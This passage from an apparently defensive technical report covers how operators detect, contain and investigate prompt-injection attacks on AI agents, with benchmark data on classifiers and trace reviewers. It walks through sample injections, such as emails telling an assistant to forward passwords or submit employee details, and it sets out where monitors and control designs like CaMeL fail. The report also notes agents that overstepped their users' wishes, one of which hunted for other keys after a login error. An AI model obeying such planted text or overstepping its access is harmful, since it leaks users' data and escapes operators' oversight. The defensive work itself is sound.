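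Attackers may have had easier options. The ClawHavoc campaign shows that criminals will target agent users on a large scale when it takes little effort. But anyone can download and scan the skills in a public marketplace, while malicious emails sit in private inboxes. Researchers would therefore find more malicious skills than malicious emails even if both were equally common.

Surveys by security vendors are a poor way to measure how often prompt injection happens. A company that can't tell an injection from an agent's mistake can't count injections accurately, and the vendor benefits from a high count.

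Injections that destroy data or spend money are probably still rare, because their victims would notice. Injections that quietly copy data are much harder to count. An operator could look for these thefts by searching its saved traces for outside instructions followed by an unexpected transfer, but the public record will include the thefts only if operators do this and publish what they find.

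## Signals that reveal an attack in progress

A signal is an observable event or pattern in traces, network traffic or account records that suggests an attack may be in progress. When a mail agent forwards a password-reset email to a stranger, each step is routine on its own. To notice the theft, the operator has to examine the steps together, which requires records of all of them.

### What has to be logged

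Each kind of record helps with attacks that the others would miss:

- The content the agent read, with its source. Without this, nobody can tell whether the user or a stranger asked for the email to be forwarded.
- Every tool call, with its arguments. A record that the agent sent a message is of little use without the recipient.
- The identity and permissions behind each call. In the ServiceNow attack, an agent used an administrator's rights to follow instructions from a user who couldn't open the restricted ticket.
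- Memory writes, with whatever was in the prompt at the time.
- Outbound connections, taken from the network as well as the agent. The hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent were not tool calls, and neither was the image request in EchoLeak.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, points out that the harness is a convenient place to collect most of these signals because the agent's actions pass through it.

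OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. An OpenTelemetry trace is a tree of "spans", each recording one operation and its start and end times. For the mail task, the top span would cover the agent's whole run, with a span below it for each model or tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields on the top span for the agent's name and version, and for the conversation ID, which links the steps of one session.

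Default traces omit much of what an investigator needs. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool span should include the tool's name, but recording the tool's arguments and results is opt-in. A default trace of the password theft would show that the agent listed the messages, opened several and sent one, but not the stranger's instructions or the recipient's address.

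The conventions recommend recording the description of any tool the agent calls, but not the full list of available tools, which can be large. This leaves a gap, because a poisoned description can steer an agent that never calls the poisoned tool. The software company TinyFish notes that the fields also identify which agent ran but not who authorised it or under what limits, so operators have to add that information themselves. The conventions are still in development, according to the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, so the field names may change.

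### Signals in the order of an attack

An attack would produce these signals in roughly this order, though few attacks produce all of them:

| Signal | What it catches | Harmless lookalike | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or instruction-like text in retrieved content | Crude injections, before the model acts on them | Setup guides, hidden text for screen readers, articles about prompt injection | Forged facts, and requests that read like ordinary business mail |
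| Tool description changed since approval | MCP rug pulls | Routine updates | New code behind an unchanged description |
| Tool call unrelated to the user's request | An agent that forwards mail when asked for a summary | A detour around an error | Misuse of a tool the task needs, such as a malicious fix for a real bug |
| Use of a decoy credential | Agents or scripts hunting for secrets | A security scan, or an agent trying to get past a login error | Theft of mail or files that needs no new credential |
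| Untrusted read, then sensitive read, then outward send | Most theft through the agent's own tools | Answering a customer's question from company files | Copies that a malicious server makes by itself, and theft spread over several sessions |
| First-seen destination, or data packed into a web address | An attacker's new server, or an image address containing a password | A new supplier, or a login link with a long random code | Approved services that pass data on, or on which the attacker has an account |
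| Memory write after untrusted content | Planted memories | Saving a contact's new phone number from an email | Poisoned entries from a source the operator trusts |
| Unusual volume or timing | Bulk copying, mass deletion | Month-end reports, scheduled jobs | One email containing one password |

Instruction-like text is easy to recognise at the extremes. In the documentation for its Prompt Shields classifier, Microsoft contrasts a friendly email containing a link with a document that tells the model to announce a security breach on the company blog. Many attacks fall in between. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email follows up on restructuring materials, lists a few normal tasks, and then states that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to look up an employee's name and address and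 submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI writes that filters on incoming text don't usually catch such well-developed attacks, because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

Whether a tool call is unrelated to the request depends on how specific the request was. "Summarise my unread mail" doesn't cover forwarding a message, but "deal with my inbox" could cover almost any action on email. Unrelated calls are harder to identify when one agent gives part of a job to a helper agent, because the helper receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's request, so everything it does seems authorised. Claude Code runs a check when an agent delegates work, while the original request is still available for comparison, and another when the helper returns its results,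 according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An operator can leave decoy credentials, like those that exposed malicious skills, where a thief would look. No legitimate task needs them, so false alarms should be rare, particularly if the alarm is triggered only when a decoy is used, not when a search reads the file containing it. But a decoy can also catch an agent that nobody has attacked. In one entry in Anthropic's log of misbehaviour by its own agents, an agent ran into a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other keys. An alarm would have been useful there too, although someone would still have had to find out whether an attacker was involved.

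When an agent reads untrusted content and sensitive data, then sends something out, it has used all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. OpenAI uses a similar idea from conventional security, source-sink analysis, in which the source is a way for the attacker to influence the agent and the sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A program can look for the three steps if each tool is labelled in advance. Once a session has used a tool that returns outsiders' text and one that returns private data, the program raises an alarm on any later call that sends something out.

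This rule is nearly useless for the mail agent because the inbox alone meets both conditions, so every reply would raise an alarm. The operator would have to narrow the rule, for instance to messages that quote one person's email and go to somebody the user hasn't mentioned. A coding agent that seldom reads outside material could probably use the broad rule.

Web addresses can be checked more strictly. If an address was already in a public index before the conversation began, it is very unlikely to contain a secret from that conversation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers therefore stop agents from automatically fetching addresses that aren't publicly indexed. OpenAI claims only that this kind of check protects against leaks through the address itself. The page may still contain misleading or harmful instructions.

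Memory writes and activity at odd hours are weak signals for a personal assistant, which is supposed to save what it learns and may be scheduled to check the inbox at 3 a.m. They are stronger signals for an agent with a narrow job, where other unusual behavior also stands out. For example, a support agent that normally opens one customer's record per ticket would rarely need to open four hundred.

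A late signal may not help the victim. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how long an operator has to intervene, from the message in which the agent first commits to something harmful to the tool call that carries it out. For injection attacks, the median was two messages. Hourly session reviews can reveal a theft afterward, but preventing one requires a check before each risky call.

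### Rules, text classifiers and trace reviewers

Operators can look for these signals with three kinds of detector. A fixed rule checks an event against a condition, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list. A classifier on incoming text is usually a small model that scores each tool result before the agent's main model reads it. A trace reviewer is a model that judges the agent's actions, usually by comparing its tool calls with the user's request.

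Fixed rules are suited to detecting changed descriptions, the use of decoy credentials and destinations not seen before, because these conditions are easy to define. They can't judge whether a call serves the user's purpose, and they may miss a slightly altered attack, as the adaptive versions of the ROGUE-AI incidents showed.

The best comparison of text classifiers is Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tested fifteen of them on the sort of data agents read. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. These results were harmless by construction because the data contained no attacks. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled any result that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

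A classifier gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold, so its detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Liu set each threshold so that 1% of harmless texts were flagged, then counted the injections caught. The table also gives the false positive rates at the classifiers' default thresholds:

| Classifier | Harmless results flagged by default, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged by default, τ-bench | Injections caught at 1% false positives, AgentDojo | Injections caught at 1% false positives, τ-bench | Injections caught at 1% false positives, BIPIA |
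|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, so it had learned what BIPIA inputs look like. None of the attacks in Liu's test were in that data, but others from the same generator were. PIGuard's training data also included, as short prompts, most of the attack texts that Liu used on τ-bench. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs was trained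 on none of the attacks, but its training data included instructions planted in documents and tool results. Training on inputs that resemble what the agent reads seems to help a classifier much more than training on the exact attack text.

Detectors can flag plainly harmless text. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's message confirming that the user's password had been updated. If the operator discards flagged results, the agent can't finish its task. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Showing it only the values, without the field names, cut its false positives on one set of results from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection. This change is easy to make, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections when the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives.

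Even the good results are optimistic, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts it was tested on, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. The attacks also weren't adapted to the classifiers. False positive rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so an operator can learn something about them before an attack by running a classifier on the agent's own harmless traffic.

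Trace reviewers get around some of these problems because they don't need to recognise the attacker's text. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results, where an injection would be, and the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the reviewer that a bad action is fine. The review works as follows:

1. Calls that only read or search files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
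2. For most other calls, the reviewer gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it says to block, it considers the same call again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

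| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Synthetic thefts missed | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer only | 8.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.4% | 5.7% | 17% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the share of thefts missed. Overeager actions are harder to catch because the agent is trying to help and the user has often said something that sounds like permission. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for these actions could be roughly 8% to 30%, and it may be much higher on deliberately ambiguous tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, describes a test on vague server administration requests in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions the testers considered unauthorised. That test involved no injection, and over a third of the actions never reached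 the reviewer.

If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer's view is too limited to show whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. The reviewer can also miss attacks that rely on forged facts, such as the fake maintainer's comment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode has improved since those tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and changed the text of one permission request to a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects,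 so they may have cared less than real users, but the result fits the earlier finding that real users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The same evaluation, by the testing company Trajectory Labs, provides better evidence that automatic reviewers help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.03% of the attacks when it ran in Codex with full access, and 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

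Reviewers have scored even higher in academic tests. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random attack above a random harmless session, where 0.5 is guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99 on injection attacks, and monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52. The second figure is low largely because of the test's design. In the harmless sessions, the agent had read the same sort of planted text and refused to follow it, so the text didn't help distinguish those sessions from attacks. A text classifier can detect an attempted attack, but it runs before the agent has decided what to do, so it can't detect whether the attempt worked.

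*Agent-Sentry* (2026) saves money by using rules or a small classifier first and calling on a language model for only 3.1% of the agent's actions. On its own benchmark, it blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless use. Results were worse for GitHub and shopping agents, which often have to act on values taken from outside text, such as product names. An attacker's value can look the same as a legitimate one.

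*DriftNet* (2026), a model trained to classify whole traces, missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms in 1,722 traces. In 11 of the misses, the hijacked agent delayed the harmful step or did only part of what the attacker wanted, so the session was normal except for one or two bad steps. In nine of the misses, the result labelled as the point of injection contained no readable instruction. *AgentTracer* (2026) compares what the user wanted with what the agent did, and detected 97.34% of injections in logs from two benchmarks. Some of its errors came from agents that strayed from the request without being attacked.

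An operator who runs the model can also monitor its internal state. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that a small classifier trained on the internal state of the open model Qwen3-8B caught 97.39% of hijackings at a 5% false positive rate. Such classifiers may depend heavily on their training data. Zenity Labs found that detectors trained to predict harmful behaviour from models' internal states on one subject, such as medical advice, usually failed on another. Those experiments didn't involve injection, but Zenity Labs reached much the same conclusion as Liu, that operators have to test a detector on traces from the agent it will protect.

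### What the four companies say they run

All four companies combine several checks. Microsoft (2025) describes its general approach to indirect injection, and Microsoft (2026) describes how its security product Defender checks an agent built in Copilot Studio before the agent acts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) is the main account of Google's approach.

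| Company | Incoming text | Proposed actions | Outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Marks untrusted text for the model, and scans documents and tool results with Prompt Shields | Defender checks a tool call before it runs | Fixed rules block known ways of leaking data |
| Google, in Chrome (Parker) | A classifier checks every page the agent sees | A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto an action | The agent may open only known public addresses when the model writes the address itself |
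| OpenAI, in ChatGPT | Relies mainly on training the model to refuse | Safeguards or confirmation for potentially dangerous actions | Safe Url detects when data from the conversation would go to a third party, then asks the user or blocks it |
| Anthropic, in Claude Code | A probe scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones | The auto mode reviewer | The reviewer is designed never to approve data theft, and checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted place |

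Google and Anthropic independently keep outside text away from the model that approves actions. Chrome's critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. For each task, Chrome is also meant to limit which sites an agent can read and which it can act on. Parker writes that Chrome launched with a simpler version that used a single list.

Neither Parker nor OpenAI's article gives error rates for these checks, so an outsider can't compare them with Anthropic's. Microsoft lets customers gather their own figures for coding agents. Defender can scan the user's prompt, each tool call and each tool result, and its audit mode records what it would have blocked without blocking it. A company can review those alerts for a few weeks and see how many were real attacks before it lets Defender block anything.

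### Why most alarms are false

As with skill screening, most alarms are false when attacks are rare, even if the false positive rate is low. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an operator runs one million sessions, of which 20 are attacks. A text classifier detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It raises

$$20\times 0.90=18$$

true alarms and

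$$999{,}980\times 0.01\approx 10{,}000$$

false ones. Only one alarm in about 560 is real.

At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take over 800 hours. The operator could instead require a second signal, such as a first-seen destination. Suppose this check detects 80% of attacks, also flags 1% of harmless sessions, and is independent of the classifier. Both then fire on

$$20\times 0.90\times 0.80\approx 14$$

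attacks and

$$999{,}980\times 0.01\times 0.01\approx 100$$

harmless sessions. About one alarm in eight is now real, and someone could check them all in a little under ten hours. The price is about four more missed attacks.

Independence does most of the work here. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two false positive rates, and let $\varphi$ be the correlation between the two signals in harmless sessions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share of harmless sessions in which both fire is

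$$ab+\varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

With both rates at 1%, this gives:

| Correlation | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 14 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 14 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 14 | 0.1% |

A correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the false alarms by eleven. The table treats the signals as independent during attacks, but this hardly matters, because two signals with these detection rates must fire together on 14 to 16 of the 20 attacks.

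The same harmless activity can trigger two signals, so their false alarms can be correlated. An employee who reads articles about prompt injection could trigger the text classifier, and a trace reviewer that sees the same articles might make the same mistake. This is another reason to hide tool results from the reviewer, as Anthropic does. Some correlated false alarms would remain, because a security researcher may have good reasons to read malicious pages and then send data to an unfamiliar server.

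Published rates also need converting before anyone uses them in a calculation like this. Liu's 1% applies to each tool result, and a session may include many. If an agent reads 20 results and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

Auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate applies to each tool call, so by the same reasoning, about a third of sessions with 100 calls would include a wrongly blocked call. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower both estimates.

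The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's probe for incoming text only adds a warning. Both can work with false positive rates that would overwhelm a security team if it had to review every alarm. An operator could use a sensitive detector to trigger automatic responses like these and alert a person only for combinations of signals.

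### The privacy cost of full traces

A full trace of the mail agent contains the user's email, including messages from people who didn't agree to the logging. It may also contain passwords, medical details and whatever the user told the agent in confidence. Anyone who breaks into the trace store gets all of this without hijacking the agent.

This is one reason OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it suggests keeping the content in separate storage, with a reference to it in the trace. An engineer fixing a slow tool could then see the sequence of calls but not the emails, while an investigator with permission could open both.

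Operators can detect many of the signals without storing content. They can identify a first-seen destination from its domain name, a changed tool description from a fingerprint, and an unusual volume from a count. Checking the order of reads and sends requires only a label for each tool. A text classifier needs the content, but it can score each result as it arrives and save only the score. Comparing calls with the user's request requires access to the request, but a reviewer can do this during the session and save only the verdict.

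An operator who saves only scores and verdicts will have trouble checking an alarm, since the text that caused it is gone. Saving the full content of flagged sessions is a reasonable compromise, but with a 1% false positive rate the operator still keeps 10,000 sessions for every million harmless ones, and loses the content of any attack that raised no alarm. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as an open problem.

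Deleting logged content after a few weeks limits the damage from a break-in, but some attacks can take months to show. If an email plants a memory in an agent, the operator may have deleted the only logged copy of that email by the time the memory changes what the agent does.

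## Containing and investigating a compromised agent

Some attacks get past every detector, so an operator also has to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Most of the measures below operate outside the model, so they still work even if the model follows every instruction the attacker wrote.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A mail agent that summarises and replies doesn't need to delete anything. A token without delete permission would have prevented the accidental deletions in the OpenClaw case and would stop malicious ones too.

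The agent should also have its own credentials, with different ones for each job. The operator can then revoke one without locking the user out, and can tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. Cline's jobs lacked this separation, since the credentials for the nightly test version also worked for regular releases. Some tools keep secrets away from the agent altogether. The security company Sophos describes one called nono, which has the operating system block access to sensitive files and keeps credentials out of the agent program's memory. It suits agents on a developer's own machine, not long-running remote ones.

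A list of allowed destinations limits where data can go, but EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the attack on Cowork each got past such a list. Whoever writes the list has to check who can receive data at each address and whether that could change. For a service with many customers, the list should name the account as well as the domain.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's commands run. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but the user has to turn this on, and according to OpenClaw's documentation the boundary isn't perfect. A sandbox limits which files a malicious script can read or encrypt, but not what the agent does with a mail token that the operator has put inside the sandbox.

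### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two helps a designer decide which limits an agent needs. It broadens the three parts of the lethal trifecta:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should be supervised, either through a person's approval or another reliable check. The limit applies to a session because planted text stays in the prompt until the session ends. An agent can change which two properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

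An ordinary mail assistant has all three. Restricting what it sends is probably the least disruptive fix, but the list of approved recipients can't include everyone who has written to the user, because that would include the attacker. C also covers more than sending. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the harmful action was marking an urgent message as read, so under a strict interpretation the user would have to approve that too.

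Meta's coding example is an agent that can access and change a company's production systems. To keep untrusted input away from it, Meta filters out text from untrusted authors. That could work inside a large company with its own code. Most coding agents also need public documentation, error reports and other people's packages, and the filter would remove much of this. They could instead work in a sandbox with no credentials and submit their code for human review, which many software teams already require.

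In the Cline attack, the issue agent had a route to the publishing credentials through a shared cache. A designer who checked only the agent's permissions could easily have counted two properties and missed this third one. Designers also have to include whatever the agent's output can reach.

Some useful agents, such as mail assistants, need all three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit to the rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule permits such agents under supervision, but the user's safety then depends on how good the supervision is.

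### Why people approve without reading

Approving requests without reading them is a reasonable habit if almost every request is harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 10,000 is malicious and that checking one properly takes ten seconds. The user would spend about 28 hours checking requests for each attack caught. A user who wrongly approves a data theft may never find out, and so may have no reason to change the habit. This may be why Claude Code's users approve nearly every request.

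Reading the request may not help either, as the forged-data attacks on the Claude extension and the coding agents showed.

Operators can make confirmation prompts more useful by showing them less often and by taking the recipient and content they display from the tool call rather than the model's explanation. Ideally, a prompt would appear only when outside text was about to determine something important, which requires the program to track where each value came from.

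### CaMeL: labelling data by origin

CaMeL, the data-tracking design mentioned earlier, comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside content. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
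2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call.

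Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three. The plan, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, has three lines:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker has posted their own address in the channel as Bob's new one, with an instruction for any assistant reading the post to forward the whole channel there. The instruction has no effect because the planning model never receives it and the program has no line that forwards anything. The quarantined model may still return the false address as Bob's. But the address is labeled as coming from the channel, so a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients blocks the call.

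The same policy blocks the message even if the address is genuine, because that address also came from the channel. For the message to be sent, the user would have to supply the address or approve the call.

### What the protection costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured how CaMeL's policies affect task completion on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, running each three times. CaMeL completed 67% of harmless runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when its policies were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. The sample is small and the margins of error are over 20 percentage points, but the drop is large.

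The policies added little security on this benchmark. Across both models' completed runs, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the remaining third, where the policies matter more.

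Planning in advance can itself keep an agent from completing a task, because the agent can't add a step after seeing an unexpected result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL without policies. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners should reduce this loss further, but they won't help with tasks that the policy forbids.

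Small models often can't write the plan. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts across 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The paper's own defence allows the agent to write only to recipients and destinations that the user has stated, and doesn't require the model to write any security rules. Under attack, it completed slightly more tasks than CaMeL (29.0% against 27.2%) with 18% of the tokens.

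*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a less favourable result for CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets the agent see results as it works, completed 59 of the tasks and let few attacks through.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because the plan has to allow for everything that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), plans needed about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker could still choose which branch the agent followed. For example, if the plan included a step for closing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement could trigger that step and send the agent to a malicious site.

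### Gaps in the tracking, and later designs

Data can lose its label when it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but a planted database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an extra email to the attacker.

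The fix sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. The fix lowered the task completion rate on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 percentage points.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps within a single agent. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it. Suppose a program first marks a customer as rich and changes this only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable never changes, so it gets no secret label even though it reveals the high balance. An attacker can't write the plan, so exploiting this would depend on the planner writing such code by chance. Planners can write risky code, however. One that was asked to follow a file's instructions exactly wrote a loop that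 could carry out any instruction in the file, and an attack used that loop when CaMeL's policies were off.

Garby and colleagues built the Randori agent on a language whose tracking rules they proved sound with a proof checker. Before seeing any outside data, its planner can approve a particular piece of it for use in a sensitive action. Randori completed 65–75% of harmless banking runs, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this without also blocking the same task when the file is genuine.

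Other designs try to save tasks that a policy would otherwise stop. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the entire plan before it runs and identifies for the planner any path that breaks a rule, so the planner can write another plan without wasting any tool calls. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a compiler to check the agent's code. Its system completes about as many tasks as CaMeL without separating planning from reading.

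*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks data flows while the agent works and tells the agent why each blocked call was blocked. If an advertisement leads a shopping agent to try to add diet pills to the basket, the system blocks the call and explains that the product must come from the user's order history, and the agent tries again. Across four benchmarks, this cut attack success from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised task completion by up to 12.7%. The results are promising but probably overstate how well the system would work in a live product, because the researchers generated policies for the benchmark tasks themselves and checked them by hand. A live product would need suitable policies for requests nobody had anticipated.

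### After an alert

When an alert looks real, the operator has to stop the harm without destroying the evidence. A sensible order is:

1. Stop the session. Pause the agent and keep its state if possible, since ending the process may erase the prompt. Stop its helper agents and scheduled runs as well, or an agent like OpenClaw may read the same email again an hour later.
2. Revoke its tokens. A stolen token works without the agent, so this can't wait for the investigation. Revoke everything the agent could reach, because a script can steal a credential without leaving a sign in the trace. Then test that the old tokens fail. Cline deleted the wrong one and told a researcher it had revoked everything, and someone used the remaining token eight days after the flaw became public.
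3. Preserve the trace. Copy the full prompt, tool results, memory and network logs to storage that the agent can't change. Ask the model provider to keep its records too. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers had agreements under which it kept none.
4. Clear poisoned memory. Remove the entries that came from the attack, and check standing instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. If the entries don't record their sources, restoring a copy from before the attack is safer, although the user loses whatever the agent has learned since.
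5. Remove the component that let the attack in, such as a skill, a tool server or a planted document. Uninstalling a skill doesn't undo its changes elsewhere, such as the entry that project-init added to Claude Code's settings.
6. Find other affected users. Search other traces for the same sender, skill fingerprint or destination. Agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same text, so one successful email is a reason to suspect more. An attacker can reword each email cheaply, but the stolen data still has to go somewhere, so the destination may be the best thing to search for.

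### Tracing the harm back to its source

To remove the right component, the investigator has to know how the attack got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool that searches for the entry point, defined as the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application.

Their main example is GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports. A user complains that a report on Nvidia's share price is wrong. The log rules out an invented answer and tampered web pages, which leaves a poisoned file in the knowledge base. But the log doesn't record individual function calls, and 1,518 calls in the program's code could have let the content in. Origin narrows them down as follows:

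1. It analyses the source code without running it, and maps how the result of each outside call could flow from one variable to the next.
2. It groups functions by what they do, such as reading the user's input, recalling stored information or assembling a prompt. Developers have to label only 2–9% of the functions, and rules infer the rest.
3. The investigator asks a broad question, such as whether stored information could reach a prompt and then influence an action. Origin returns the part of the map where this is possible.
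4. The investigator picks a start and an end within that part, and Origin lists the possible paths between them.

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight incidents in five open-source applications, covering both injection and poisoned memory or files. It led the analyst to the correct entry point in all eight, with two queries in five cases and four in the other three. After the broad question, the analyst had 6–36% of the map left to inspect. Of three existing code analysis tools, two failed on every incident and the third found part of the correct path in only one, even when the researchers gave them the correct start and end.

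Eight incidents are a small test, but a more serious limitation is that Origin is for applications whose code fixes the order of steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents like OpenClaw, in which the model chooses the next tool at run time, because the source code alone doesn't determine which tool let the content in. Origin did work on the coding agent SWE-agent, where the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside the model's loop. Origin also identifies a function call, not the attacker's text. If the application logged the call's arguments, the investigator can find the poisoned file. Otherwise, developers can use the result to decide where to add logging.

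For an agent that chooses its own tools, the investigator has to work backwards through the trace. In the password theft, the investigator would take the recipient's address from the harmful call and search earlier tool results for the place it first appeared, which would be the stranger's email. CaMeL's labels would supply this link directly. A text search can fail if the attacker encoded the address or split it between messages. Even if the search finds the address, that doesn't prove the email caused the theft. The investigator can test this by replaying the session several times with imitation tools, with and without the suspicious email, much as Wang and colleagues did with their reconstructed incidents.

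### What an incident report should contain

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should record. Here is how the main items would apply to the password theft:

| Item | Entry for the mail agent |
|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | The user's request for a summary, and the model's reasoning before it forwarded the password email |
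| Outside data and its origin | The stranger's email, with its sender and time of arrival |
| Data read and written | The messages opened, and anything saved to memory |
| Autonomy allowed and used | The agent could send mail without approval, and nobody approved this message |
| Tools available and used | Versions of the mail tools, and each call with its arguments and result |
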